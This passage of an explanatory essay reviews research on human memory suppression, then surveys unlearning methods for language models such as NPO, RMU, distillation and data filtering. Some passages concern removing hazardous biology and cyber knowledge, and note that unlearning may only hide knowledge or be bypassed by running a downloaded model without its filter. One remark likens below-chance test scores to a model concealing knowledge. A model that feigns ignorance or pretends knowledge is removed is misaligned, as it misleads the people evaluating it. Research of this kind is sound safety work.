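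Low statistical power probably explains many of the failed replications with smaller samples. Wessel and colleagues calculate that Anderson and Green's sample of 32 had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.45. If the true effect is nearer 0.3, the chance falls to about 50%. Detecting an effect of 0.2 with 95% probability would take 272 people, so Wolsink and colleagues' 80 participants were too few for an effect that small. But Wiechert and colleagues' 150 participants would almost certainly have been enough to detect an effect of 0.3.

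If low power gives a typical small experiment about an even chance of a significant result, around half should fail. Wessel and colleagues, however, describe the published record as mostly positive. Either the true effect was larger in the laboratories that reported successes, or some failures were never published. Wessel's first sample stayed unpublished for almost 20 years, but her 2007 experiment, which did find forgetting with the original cues, also took about 13 years to be published. The psychologist Amanda Barnier has mentioned four studies of people's own memories that found no effect and do not seem to have been published as an article.

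Meta-analysts can look for missing studies by plotting each result against its precision. Small studies should scatter evenly around the average, so a gap on the side of weak or negative results suggests that some are missing. In an earlier version of Stramaccia and colleagues' analysis, this method suggested that about six results were missing from a plot of 27 for healthy people. Such a gap can also have other causes, such as stronger procedures in smaller studies. *Forgetting as a Consequence of Retrieval Suppression* (Clark, 2021), an earlier version of the large meta-analysis, included unpublished studies to reduce the problem of missing results, but researchers can only include the ones they find.

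Some critics ask whether the results depend on who runs the experiment. Michael Anderson, who introduced the task, is an author of both the Chinese study and the large meta-analysis. *Can People Really Suppress Unwanted Thoughts?* (Zhao, Verschuere and Wiechert, 2025) examined authorship effects and the conditions that favour forgetting. An authorship effect would be ambiguous, since experienced researchers may give better instructions or may be more inclined to choose analyses that support their theory. It also could not explain every positive result, because Wessel's and Tomlinson's teams found losses with the original cues, although both doubted the usual interpretation.

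Wolsink and colleagues cite Zhao and colleagues' work on test conditions when they suggest that their own experiment might have worked better with breaks, a questionnaire partway through to check that people understood the task, and screening for lack of sleep. Wiechert and colleagues included the breaks and the questionnaire but did not exclude people who had slept badly. If the forgetting does need such favourable conditions, it may be rare outside the laboratory. Researchers also need to fix the conditions before they see the results, because they can always find something to improve in a failed experiment.

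Suppression probably causes some forgetting when people are tested with the original cues, at least in person. Most of the larger laboratory samples show this effect, including those collected by sceptical researchers. The evidence for forgetting with new cues is weaker. Clark and colleagues estimated that this effect is almost as large, but Wessel's four samples and the online experiment showed very little, and the Chinese students' recall fell just as much for words they had practised as for words they had suppressed.

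### The multisite replication

A replication at many sites could reduce several of these problems, since it can use a large sample and an agreed procedure and does not depend on one laboratory. Usman Afzali, a researcher on one such project, described the plan in a note first posted in 2021. The project is a registered report that compares two instructions, thought substitution and thought avoidance.

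Kevin van Schie, who, with Anderson, has defended the role of inhibition, presented the project in Barcelona in May 2026. The programme, APS's *Forgetting By Design* (2026), also lists a talk by Sera Wiechert on why suppression succeeds or fails. The session summary, which covers four lines of research, describes memory suppression as observable but "context-sensitive" and gives no figures for the replication. As of December 2026, the team does not appear to have published its results.

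A null result could be very precise. If 2,000 people followed each instruction, for example, the margin of error around *d* would be about 0.04, or less than one percentage point of recall if scores vary as much as they did online. A result close to zero would rule out a typical loss of 6 points under the procedure the sites used. It would also suggest that publication bias or unusual conditions had inflated the average in the meta-analyses. The evidence for inhibition from experiments that used the task would look weaker too, because many had only a few dozen participants.

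People could keep a memory out of mind without making it harder to recall later, so a null result on later recall would not show that they are unable to suppress it. MRC CBU's *How the brain stops unwanted thoughts* (2025) describes a review by Anderson and two colleagues of the brain evidence for a general stopping process. That evidence is based largely on what happens during suppression, so it could hold even if later recall turned out to be normal.

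A null result with word pairs would also not affect the evidence that people can forget whole lists on instruction, which comes from a different procedure. And it would not settle what happens to people's memories of their own lives, for which Clark and colleagues found larger effects.

A positive result would not by itself show how suppression causes forgetting. If only the people who thought of substitutes forgot the words, the result would favour interference. If people who avoided the thought without using substitutes also forgot them, inhibition would become more plausible. To test whether suppression affects the memory itself, researchers would still need to look for forgetting with new cues and check that practised words did not show the same loss.

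## Repression, rebound and tests for memories people do not report

In *Suppressing unwanted memories by executive control*, Anderson and Green proposed that the mental control people use in the think/no-think task "may provide a viable model for repression", Freud's term for pushing unwanted memories into the unconscious. This brought their experiment on word pairs into a bitter dispute about whether people can lose all awareness of childhood abuse for years and later recover an accurate memory of it.

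### Repressed and recovered memories

*The Return of the Repressed* (Otgaar, Howe and colleagues, 2019) divides the claim about repression into three parts: people automatically and unconsciously repress traumatic experiences, the repressed memories make them ill, and they must recover the memories to get better. In the 1990s, many therapists who believed this took anxiety or an eating disorder as a sign of forgotten abuse. They looked for the memory with hypnosis, dream interpretation and guided imagery. Some patients came to remember abuse and took the people they remembered as their abusers to court.

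Memory researchers suspected that the techniques were producing some of these memories. In 1995, Loftus and Pickrell asked 24 people about four events from their childhood, supposedly described by their parents. One event, getting lost in a shopping mall at about the age of five, had never happened. After three suggestive interviews, six people said it had. *Belief in Unconscious Repressed Memory Persists* (Otgaar, Howe and colleagues, 2021) cites a later review of such experiments that classified 30% of participants' accounts as false memories. In another 23%, participants accepted that the event had happened but did not appear to remember it.

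These experiments show that suggestion can create a memory of a whole event. They do not show how often therapy does this, or whether a particular patient's memory is false. In a survey of 2,326 Americans, people whose therapists had raised the possibility of repressed abuse were 20 times as likely as other clients to report recovering memories of abuse in therapy. Some therapists may have raised it because of something the client had already said, so suggestion may not explain the whole difference.

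A recovered memory can also be true without repression. People may forget an event in the ordinary way and remember it years later when something reminds them of it. Others may have remembered the event all along but understood only as adults that it was abuse, and the shock can feel like recovering a memory. Brewin argues in *Tilting at Windmills* that researchers already agree recovered memories may be genuine, false or a mixture. He thinks critics have concentrated on unconscious repression, a mechanism that few scholars defend.

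Otgaar and colleagues replied that the idea survives under other names, especially dissociative amnesia, a diagnosis in the American psychiatric manual DSM-5. The manual describes this amnesia as always potentially reversible because the person has successfully stored the memory. The 2019 paper argues that nobody can test this, because only the person's report can show that the memory was stored, and once the person reports it, it is no longer inaccessible.

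The objection is too strong as a general rule, because savings and indirect tests can reveal a memory that someone cannot report. But those tests require a record of what the person experienced and a comparison with someone who did not experience it, and therapists rarely have either. Without them, a patient's failure to remember an event may have a simpler explanation than repression. For example, one published report of psychological amnesia described two children who had seen lightning strike. Side flashes from the bolt had knocked both unconscious, so they had probably never formed the memory.

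### The think/no-think task as a model

Anderson and Green suggested that repression could begin as a deliberate act. Someone who keeps encountering reminders of a bad experience may learn to think of something else each time. If this becomes a habit, the memory may stay inhibited even when the person no longer intends to avoid it. Repression would then require only the ordinary ability to stop an unwanted response, not a special defence against trauma. Their experiments tested deliberate suppression, but not whether it later becomes automatic.

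Ineke Wessel reviewed the proposal in *Suppression-Induced Forgetting as a Model for Repression* (2024). She focused on forgetting with new cues, found no reliable estimate of its size, and could not tell how much publication bias had affected the literature. She also considered the effect hard to study in people's memories of their own lives, which are complex and differ from person to person. She called it "questionable" whether the effect was a viable model of repression. Clark and colleagues have since estimated the average loss with new cues, but their estimate does not resolve her doubts about publication bias.

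Even if the effect is real, it falls far short of the clinical claim. After 16 attempts at suppression, people still recall most of the words, whereas a repressed memory is supposed to be missing altogether. Defenders can fairly reply that 16 attempts take only about a minute and that someone might avoid a painful memory for years, but no experiment has followed anyone doing this.

Some researchers have come closer by asking people to provide memories from their own lives and learn a personal cue for each. In several studies described in *Everything you ever wanted to know about the Think/No-Think task*, people who suppressed a memory later recalled fewer details or had more trouble recalling its main points. But Otgaar and colleagues wrote in 2021 that no research had convincingly shown suppression of autobiographical memories in the laboratory. The disagreement is partly about what counts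 as forgetting, because a person can lose details of a holiday and still know that they went on it.

Evidence about trauma is also mixed. In the 2018 experiment with new cues described earlier, students who reported more trauma in their lives forgot more of what they suppressed, possibly because they had more practice at suppressing memories. But Nair and Reddy describe a study in which patients with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) forgot less after suppression than trauma survivors who had not developed the disorder, and those with the worst symptoms forgot least. The patients could not keep the memory out of mind. Neither result shows that trauma causes repression.

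Another difference from Freud's theory is that suppression weakened a memory's influence in the word puzzles that Wang and colleagues used, whereas a repressed memory is supposed to keep influencing a person from the unconscious. Hu, Bergstrom and colleagues, in *Suppressing Unwanted Memories Reduces Their Unintended Influences*, draw a similar conclusion from a wider set of studies. If they are right, suppression is a better model of forgetting than of repression as Freud described it.

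### White bears and the monitoring theory

Many people believe that trying not to think of something makes them think of it more. Dostoevsky gave the example of a polar bear, and in 1987 the psychologist Daniel Wegner and his colleagues tested the idea. They asked people to signal whenever they thought of a white bear over several minutes. Some people first tried not to think of it. When they were later allowed or asked to think of the bear, they often reported more thoughts of it than people who had never tried to suppress it. Psychologists call this increase the rebound effect.

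Wegner explained the rebound of suppressed thoughts with two mental processes. One is a deliberate, effortful search for something else to think about. The other is an automatic monitor that checks whether the unwanted thought is coming back. Because the monitor has to keep looking for that thought, it keeps the thought easy to bring to mind. Suppression works as long as the person can keep finding distractions. If they are tired or busy, the search falters while the monitor continues, and the thought should return more often than if they had not tried to suppress it.

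Other explanations of the rebound do not involve a monitor. People may look at a computer to distract themselves from the bear, and the computer may then remind them of it. They may resent the ban and enjoy breaking it afterwards. Or they may notice that the bear keeps coming to mind and conclude that they must want to think about it.

Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020), in *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, combined 31 studies that compared people suppressing a thought with people concentrating on it. When people faced no other demands, the suppressors had the thought much less during the suppression period (*d* = −1.38), as expected given the opposite instructions. But when people also had to remember a string of numbers, work under time pressure or put up with pain, the suppressors had the thought more often, or more readily, than those concentrating on it (*d* = 0.34).

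The reversal fits Wegner's theory, but the choice of comparison group may exaggerate it. A demanding task also makes it harder to concentrate on a white bear, so part of the difference may come from people who were told to concentrate on it thinking of it less. The meta-analysis left out comparisons with people who could think about whatever they liked, so it cannot show whether busy people who suppress a thought have it more often than they would if they left it alone.

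The rebound afterwards was small (*d* = 0.19, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.35). It was no longer significant after a correction for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, though such corrections are unreliable when results vary this much. According to *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, 46% of the comparisons went in the opposite direction. The true average rebound is quite possibly close to zero.

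### Why the two tasks seem to disagree

Suppression supposedly makes a thought come back more often in white-bear experiments and makes a memory harder to recall in think/no-think experiments. Both could be true, because the experiments measure different things. A person who has spent five minutes trying not to think of white bears may think of them often afterwards, but would not be expected to forget the phrase "white bear". Someone who has suppressed MAPLE may find it harder to recall when shown WAFFLE, but the experimenters do not usually count how often that person thinks of maples afterwards.

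The instructions also differ. White-bear experimenters name the forbidden thought, so people have to remember what not to think about. In the think/no-think task, people see only the cue WAFFLE and can try to stop MAPLE before it comes to mind. Anderson and Huddleston consider naming the thought the main weakness of the white-bear procedure. But people with no other task suppress a named thought well enough at the time, so naming it does not make suppression impossible. Naming the thought may also be closer to real life, since people troubled by a memory generally know which one it is.

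The results of white-bear and no-think experiments agree better during suppression. People with nothing else to do can keep white bears mostly out of mind, and the unwanted word intrudes less and less over repeated no-think trials. People who have more intrusions in one task also tend to have more in the other. The results disagree mainly about what happens after suppression, where both effects are small and both have failed to appear in some experiments.

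The online experiment by Wiechert and colleagues is the strongest evidence against suppression-induced forgetting, but it does not support the idea that suppression strengthens a memory. If a monitor kept suppressed words easy to bring to mind, people should have recalled them better than baseline words, and they did not.

Many therapists nevertheless regard suppression as harmful, partly because people with depression, PTSD and other disorders score highly on a questionnaire called the White Bear Suppression Inventory. However, the questionnaire measures both attempts to avoid thoughts and recurring intrusions of unwanted thoughts. When researchers scored these separately, intrusions usually predicted symptoms, while attempts at suppression usually did not. Mamat, Levy and Bayley (2024), in *Reconsidering thought suppression and ironic processing*, add that suppression also lost favour because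 it was associated with the recovered-memory dispute. Therapies that have patients confront painful memories do work well for PTSD, which is a good reason not to recommend avoidance to those patients, whether or not suppressed thoughts rebound.

### Concealed-information tests

If people can keep a memory from coming to mind, they might also be able to hide it from an examiner. In a concealed-information test, an examiner looks for signs that someone recognizes details they claim not to know. Suppose a thief took a ring. The examiner shows the suspect the words "watch", "ring", "necklace", "bracelet" and "brooch", and records a bodily response such as sweating, or a brain wave called the P300. The P300 is a change in voltage at the scalp that begins roughly 300 milliseconds after a person sees something rare and meaningful. The word "ring" should stand out from the other four only to the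 thief.

One strong response proves little, because one of the five items will always produce the strongest response. But with five such questions, the probability that an innocent person responds most strongly to the correct item every time is (1/5)⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. This figure holds only if the innocent person has not heard the details from the police or the news, and no item stands out for other reasons. The test can also miss a thief who never noticed the details.

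Tests that use brain activity to detect memories are also less reliable if people can partly control recognition. Bergström and colleagues (2013) recorded brain activity while people who had carried out a mock crime saw reminders of it. When participants tried to suppress their memory of the crime, the brain responses associated with remembering weakened, and some of them escaped detection.

Hu and colleagues (2015) had people steal a ring in the laboratory and then try to suppress the memory during a concealed-information test. Suppression reduced the P300 brain wave so much that the researchers could not use it to tell guilty people from innocent ones. A later, slower wave still separated the two groups, perhaps because it reflected the conflict between recognizing the ring and trying not to.

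The researchers also gave a behavioural test in which people sorted sentences by pressing keys as quickly as they could. People usually respond faster when a sentence describing something they did shares a key with sentences that are plainly true. This advantage was weaker in those who had suppressed the theft. The test measures how strongly and quickly a memory influences a response, so this result does not show that they had forgotten stealing the ring. The thieves had also committed a harmless crime shortly before, on the experimenters' instructions, and a real offender may find the memory harder to control.

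Tests can also reveal memories that people say they do not have. People with dissociative identity disorder often say that one of their identities cannot remember what another has learned. Huntjens and colleagues checked this with several kinds of material, using direct and indirect tests, and found that the information had passed between identities.

### Forced-choice tests for feigned amnesia

Some people who say they cannot remember are pretending, and brain scans may not expose them. In one study that Otgaar and colleagues (2019) discuss, when two patients with apparent amnesia saw faces they said they did not recognize, activity rose in the prefrontal cortex and fell in the hippocampus. People who deliberately suppress a memory show a similar pattern. The researchers had not tested whether the patients were feigning, although both had possible motives. One was worried about his coming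 marriage, and the other was on leave from work after an accident.

A forced-choice test needs no scanner. The examiner writes questions about the event, each with one correct and one incorrect answer that seem equally likely to someone who knows nothing about it. Was the bag red or green? Did the robber leave by the front door or the back? The suspect must choose an answer even when they say they are only guessing. (Psychologists also use the name "symptom-validity test" for questionnaires that catch exaggeration by listing bizarre symptoms, which work in a different way.)

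With 50 questions, someone who remembers nothing should get about 25 right. The probability of getting *k* right by guessing is the number of ways to choose *k* questions out of 50, divided by the 2⁵⁰ possible patterns of right and wrong answers. Suppose the suspect gets 15 right. The relevant probability is that of a score at least this low:

P(15 or fewer correct) = [C(50, 0) + C(50, 1) + … + C(50, 15)] / 2⁵⁰ ≈ 0.003

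Here C(50, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* questions. A person guessing would score this low about once in 300 tests. More likely, the suspect recognized many of the correct answers and avoided them. Someone who knew 20 answers, gave the wrong one each time and guessed on the other 30 would get 15 right on average. A score well below chance is therefore evidence of knowledge, and the same reasoning applies to a language model's answers on a multiple-choice test.

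The figure of 0.003 is the probability that someone with genuine amnesia would score 15 or lower by luck, not the probability that the suspect is innocent. If an examiner tested 1,000 people with genuine amnesia, about three would score that low. The calculation also fails if the wrong answers are more plausible than the right ones, so examiners should first try the questions on people who know nothing about the event. A sincere person with a false memory could also score below chance if someone had convinced them of a version of the event with many wrong details.

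The more serious limitation is that the test misses many people who are hiding what they know. At the usual 5% threshold, an examiner would suspect anyone with 18 or fewer correct answers. This would catch about 90% of people who knew 20 answers and avoided them all, but only about 32% of those who knew ten and did the same. It would rarely catch someone who knew every answer but tossed a coin for each question, because that person would score like someone with genuine amnesia.

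The test also depends on the person recognizing the right answer. If suppression or amnesia keeps a stored memory from coming to mind, the person does not know which answers to avoid and will score near the chance score of 25. If a trace of the memory still makes the right answers feel slightly more familiar, the score may rise above chance. A score near chance therefore cannot show whether the memory is lost, the memory is stored but inaccessible, or the person is lying carefully.

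## What unlearning methods change in a language model

Most unlearning methods fine-tune the model briefly. Training normally lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts text. For a question *x* with the answer *y*, the loss is −log π(*y*|*x*), where π(*y*|*x*) is the probability the model gives that answer. Unlearning methods use a different loss on the forget set, and they differ mainly in what that loss trains the model to do.

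Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti is one of TOFU's fictional authors. His father is a florist and his mother is a game developer. To make a model forget this, someone could make the word "florist" unlikely when the model is asked about the father's job, scramble the model's internal processing of that question, or train the model to give a different answer. They could also leave the model unchanged and block the answer before it reaches the user.

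### Making the answer less likely

The simplest method, gradient ascent, adjusts the weights to lower log π(*y*|*x*) on the forget set, whereas ordinary training raises it. This is meant to undo the effect of training on those examples. Lizzo and Heck trace its use in language models to a 2023 paper by Jang and colleagues.

The loss used in gradient ascent has no lower limit. Cutting the probability of "florist" from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers the loss exactly as much as cutting it from 1 to 0.01, even though the model was already unlikely to give that answer. Training therefore keeps reducing the probability, which damages the rest of the model. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call this catastrophic collapse. When they tried to make a model forget two of TOFU's 200 authors, gradient ascent came closest to the retrained reference model at the sixth training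 step and then got drastically worse. In longer runs, the model produced gibberish. A developer could stop early, but the right moment varied from case to case with no clear pattern.

Gradient ascent also treats every word alike. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, give the example of a sentence about when the author of a certain book was born. Gradient ascent makes "the author of" and "was born in" less likely along with the date, although only the date is secret. Developers usually counter this by training on the retain set at the same time:

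*L* = *L*(forget) + λ · *L*(retain)

λ sets the weight given to the retain set. The second term can be the ordinary loss on retained examples, as in the method called gradient difference, or a penalty for predictions that differ from the original model's.

Zhang and colleagues changed the first term. They started from preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. Their negative preference optimization (NPO) drops the preferred answer and treats everything in the forget set as rejected. Let *r* be the probability the model now gives an answer, divided by the probability the original model gave it. The NPO loss is the average over the forget set of

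(2/β) · log(1 + *r*^β)

where β is a positive number the developer chooses. As *r* falls towards zero, so does the loss, and it can go no lower. Each example pushes on the weights in the same direction as in gradient ascent, but with its strength multiplied by

2*r*^β / (1 + *r*^β)

At the start, *r* and this multiplier are both 1, so NPO is identical to gradient ascent. Suppose β is 1 and "florist" has dropped to a tenth of its original probability. The multiplier is then 2 × 0.1 / 1.1, or about 0.18, so training pushes this answer down less than a fifth as hard as gradient ascent would. If β is very small, the multiplier stays near 1 for much longer and NPO approaches gradient ascent.

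For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient ascent moves the model away from its starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves it only in proportion to the logarithm of that number. On TOFU, they tested methods for making a model forget 20 authors. NPO with a retain term was the only method that both passed the statistical comparison with the reference model and left most of the model's abilities intact. Up to a point, giving the retain term more weight also improved the forgetting. They suspect that the retain term preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the fact, which would produce fluent wrong answers like those of a retrained model.

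Later methods refine the same idea. SimNPO drops the comparison with the original model and adjusts for answer length. UNDIAL takes the original model's predictions, lowers the scores of the words to be forgotten, and trains the model to match the result. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, November 2026) still used gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO as baselines alongside these newer methods.

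All these losses depend only on the probability of an output, so suppressing the output can satisfy them as well as removing the knowledge can. Ren and colleagues argue that gradient ascent usually produces only suppression, in effect training the model to make errors whenever material from the forget set appears in the prompt. They cite experiments in which researchers put a forgotten question next to an ordinary one, and the model failed both. Losing a few facts about one author should not make a model fail an unrelated question. But the model could have lost the facts and also learned to fail when the prompt mentions them, so these experiments are better evidence that training added a response than that the knowledge survived.

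Task arithmetic is a cruder way to reverse training. The developer trains a copy of the model further on the unwanted material, measures how much each weight changed, and subtracts a multiple of that change from the original weight. This assumes that the further training changes the same weights that already stored the material.

### Scrambling internal activations

As a model reads text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token (a word or part of a word) and passes it on to the next layer. Researchers call these lists hidden activations. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced, changes the activations at one chosen layer and leaves the output out of the loss altogether. Its loss has two parts:

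*L*(forget) = average of ‖*h*(new) − *c*·**u**‖² over tokens in the forget set

*L*(retain) = average of ‖*h*(new) − *h*(old)‖² over tokens in the retain set

Here *h*(old) and *h*(new) are the activations before and after unlearning, and **u** is a fixed random direction. The first part drives the activations for every forgotten text towards the same meaningless point. The number *c* makes these activations unusually large, which makes them hard for later layers to process. The second part keeps the activations for other text unchanged.

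RMU lowered the model Zephyr-7B's scores on multiple-choice questions about knowledge close to what a weapon-maker would need. Its score fell from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on those about cyberattacks. Guessing would score 25% on either set. The model's score on a broad test of general knowledge fell by only one point, but it lost much of its knowledge of basic virology and computer security. The retain set was made up of Wikipedia articles, partly because text on subjects closer to the forgotten material tended to teach the model that material again.

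RMU trains only three layers and leaves the rest of the weights unchanged. The paper that introduced it concedes that it perhaps "obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". But the same researchers also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that look for the right answer in a model's activations, and these did only slightly better than guessing. They took this as a sign that RMU does more than hide information superficially. However, a probe can only search the activations the altered model produces, and RMU has scrambled those. Knowledge could survive in the untouched weights without appearing in the activations.

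Shkabrii and colleagues describe RMU as one of the most widely used unlearning methods, but point out that if it gives all the text about Basil's parents the same activations, later layers cannot distinguish the father from the mother. To measure this effect, they invented 1,024 people, each with one of eight occupations and one of eight university majors. They trained a model on both facts about everyone, then used RMU to remove the occupations of 256 people while preserving their majors. The model's accuracy on those people's occupations fell close to the 12.5% expected from guessing, but its accuracy on their majors also fell, from 99% to 19%.

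Their own method, PINT, asks for less. It trains the model until its final activations for a forgotten text no longer help to predict the next token, without requiring those activations to be alike. A statistic called HSIC measures the dependence between the two, and it is zero exactly when they are independent. Shkabrii and colleagues proved that

*EM* − *EM*(guess) ≤ *C* · √HSIC

*EM* is the share of tokens in the forget set that the model predicts correctly, and *EM*(guess) is the share it would predict correctly without any memorization (mostly common words such as "was"). *C* depends on how abruptly the model's predictions change as its activations change. Reducing HSIC to zero therefore removes verbatim recall of the forget set beyond what guessing would produce, as long as *C* does not grow to compensate, which it did not in the experiments.

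With PINT, the model kept 97% accuracy on the majors. Asked about Basil's parents, it named an actor and a professor of literature, while a retrained model named a doctor and a military officer. Both answers are plausible and wrong, as one would expect from a model that never saw the facts. The proof covers only what the final activations reveal about the forgotten wording, so it does not show that earlier layers lost the information. On a test using BBC news articles, every method, including PINT, reduced the model's usefulness by at least a third before its answers about the articles became as poor as a retrained model's.

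Other researchers have kept RMU's approach and changed its target. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) shifts activations mainly along the dimensions that matter most for the forgotten topic. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaces the random direction with one associated with truthfulness. Models trained this way still unlearned the hazardous material and also gave more truthful answers on a separate test, so the choice of target can affect behaviour unrelated to the forget set.

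### Training a refusal or a substitute

A developer can also choose a new answer *ỹ* and train the model to give it, with the ordinary loss

−log π(*ỹ*|*x*)

The new answer may be "I don't know" or a plausible falsehood, such as that Basil's father was a doctor. This loss does not include the true answer. The true answer becomes less likely only because probabilities must add up to one, so raising the probability of "doctor" lowers the probability of something else.

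Training a model to refuse teaches it what to produce as well as what to avoid, so it is less likely to produce gibberish than a model trained with gradient ascent. But such models tend to refuse other questions too. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained to answer "I don't know" about forgotten authors also gave that answer to common-sense questions. Refusing also differs from what a retrained model would usually do, which is to make up an answer.

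A false answer is less noticeable than a refusal. In an early example from 2023, Eldan and Russinovich tried to make a model forget the Harry Potter books. According to Lizzo and Heck, Eldan and Russinovich first trained a second model further on the books to find out which words became more likely, then replaced the distinctive expressions with generic ones and trained the original model on the result. When the subject is a real person, though, a convincing false answer may be worse for them than a refusal.

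### Filters around an unchanged model

Some systems described as unlearning don't change the model's weights. A classifier can check each question and reject those about a forbidden subject. Another design keeps the forbidden material in a searchable store and, when a question matches some of it, adds an instruction to keep that material confidential. Ren and colleagues also describe a chain of four AI agents in which one answers, one writes redacted versions of the answer, one scores them, and one composes the final reply.

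A more elaborate filter adjusts the scores the model uses to pick its next word. The developer trains a small assistant model to reproduce the information in the forget set and little else, then subtracts its scores from the main model's. Suppose the main model scores "florist" at 9 and "doctor" at 6, and the assistant scores them at 7 and 2. After subtraction, "florist" has 2 and "doctor" has 4, so the system answers "doctor". On other subjects, the assistant scores all words about equally, so subtracting its scores changes little.

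Filters do little harm to a model's other abilities, and a developer can add or remove them at any time. But they can be slow, and the subtraction method requires keeping more than one model in memory. The information is also still in the weights. This matters less when people can use the model only through a company's website, because they cannot switch the filter off, but anyone who downloads the model can run it without one.

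Adapters are a similar case. They are small sets of extra weights that a developer trains while freezing the original ones, so removing them restores the original model, even if the developer trained them with gradient ascent.

### Methods meant to leave no trace

The surest way to remove information from a model is to retrain it without that information. SISA training, which researchers developed before large language models, reduces the retraining required. It splits the data into portions, trains a small model on each, and combines their predictions. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model that saw it. With ten equal portions, that is at most a tenth of the work. But the developer has to plan for SISA from the beginning, and Lizzo and Heck consider it rarely practical for large language models because it needs special training procedures and much more storage.

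Filtering removes material from the training data before training starts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this for biology that could help someone make a weapon. They used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 relevant scientific documents. They kept any training document with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, without further checks. The rest could go to a classifier, a small language model trained to tell hazardous biology from ordinary biology and other text.

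The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each. For the filtered models, the main phase of training excluded every document that the word list had flagged. In a shorter final phase, one model's training data again excluded all flagged documents, while another's included those that the classifier had cleared. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training, and the filtered models were no worse at unrelated tasks. They could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. Filtering therefore adds little computation for a developer who is about to train a model anyway, but it doesn't help with an existing model unless the developer retrains it from scratch.

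Distillation offers a way to start over with less work. A new model, the student, learns to reproduce the predictions of an existing model, the teacher. To test the limits of output training, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English one until the two gave almost identical predictions on text in both languages. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had forgotten Korean, but it relearned the language much faster than the English model could learn it. A student that started with random weights and was trained to imitate the same English model learned Korean no faster than the English model did.

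The two imitators had learned the same behaviour and differed only in their starting weights. This suggests that a model that imitates a teacher learns its behaviour but not the abilities its outputs no longer show. Lee and colleagues therefore applied ordinary unlearning methods to a model and used it to teach a student that started with random weights. The student learned most of what the teacher still did well and was much slower than the teacher to relearn the forgotten skill. This teaching step, called distillation, helped less when unlearning had left the teacher with a poor balance between losing the target skill and keeping the others, as RMU did on arithmetic problems.

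Training a student from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it. They replaced its weights θ with

(1 − α) · θ + α · β · *N*

where *N* is random noise and α and β are numbers between 0 and 1. (This β has nothing to do with the one in NPO.) With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, each weight keeps 40% of its value and gains a little noise. The damaged model then learns from the undamaged one until it has recovered nearly all of the wanted abilities. A larger α removes more of the unwanted knowledge but makes the repair take longer. At the strongest setting, the procedure resisted relearning as well as retraining on perfectly filtered data did, for 60 to 80% of the computing power, and someone had to label only 0.01% of the training data as wanted or unwanted.

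These results come from small models that the researchers had trained themselves. With Gemma-2-2B, an existing model from Google, the procedure lowered the score on a general knowledge test by almost 5%. Lee and colleagues think the repair was too short, because they could use only a tiny fraction as much text as the model had originally learned from.

### Choosing the forget set

All these methods, except some of the filters, need someone to decide which text to forget or leave out. The choice is obvious in TOFU, because everything the model learned about an invented author came from one known set of questions and answers. It is much less obvious for a well-known song. Jha and Allouah looked for the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up" in part of one model's training data and found that five-word matches from at least 147 documents covered 94% of the song. Elsewhere they found the lyrics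 in a file of computer code and a review of a sandwich. About a fifth of the words in a recent song by The Weeknd already appeared in data collected before its release, because the song quotes a poem from 1910.

Jha and Allouah tested how much this matters by trying to make models stop reproducing 50 songs and books. They divided each work into short passages and counted how many the model could continue word for word with a probability of at least one in a thousand. They built one forget set by searching the training data for related text, and another from the text of the works themselves, including the passages in the test. The table shows the percentage of these passages that the models could no longer continue, averaged over three models, and the change in their average score on six tests of general ability.

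| Forget set | Method | Requested works (%) | Other works (%) | General ability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a search | SimNPO | 10.5 | 18.7 | −0.2 |
| From a search | UNDIAL | 98.2 | 83.5 | −1.3 |
| From a search | RMU | 32.8 | 35.5 | −12.7 |
| The works themselves | SimNPO | 100.0 | 84.9 | −5.1 |
| The works themselves | UNDIAL | 100.0 | 84.1 | +0.1 |
| The works themselves | RMU | 67.5 | 66.1 | −5.9 |

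SimNPO's effect ranged from almost nothing to complete suppression depending on the forget set, while the choice of set hardly mattered with UNDIAL. The sets also differed in size, so the models trained for longer on some than on others. No combination suppressed only the works that someone had asked to remove. Whenever a method suppressed most of them, it also suppressed most of the songs and books that nobody had complained about. Jha and Allouah suspect that different works draw on the same supporting text. Alternatively, the training may have made the models worse at reciting anything.

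A finding from the standard benchmarks also suggests that these methods act on something broader than individual documents. Ren and colleagues cite a study in which using a random 5% of the forget set produced about as much unlearning as using all of it. If the method erased each document's contribution separately, the model should have kept most of what it learned from the other 95%.

### What deserves the name

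Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that most of these methods should not be called unlearning. They would reserve the word for methods that start from a precisely specified forget set and at least approximately match the retrained reference model. Researchers may choose how to measure the difference, but the comparison must always be with retraining. They classify gradient ascent and NPO as suppression, RMU as obfuscation, and training a model to say "I don't know" as refusal.

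One reason Yoon and colleagues give is that a model can learn skills as well as facts from its training data. Suppose a company trains a model on mathematical solutions taken without permission from a competitor's model, and later has to make it unlearn them. The model might refuse every question in the stolen set and still be better at mathematics for having trained on it. A test that only checks for the original answers would count this as a success. Another reason is that a request such as "forget Stephen King" is unclear until someone decides whether it covers his life, his novels or the films based on them. Yoon and colleagues see that as a policy decision, which a list of documents to delete does not require.

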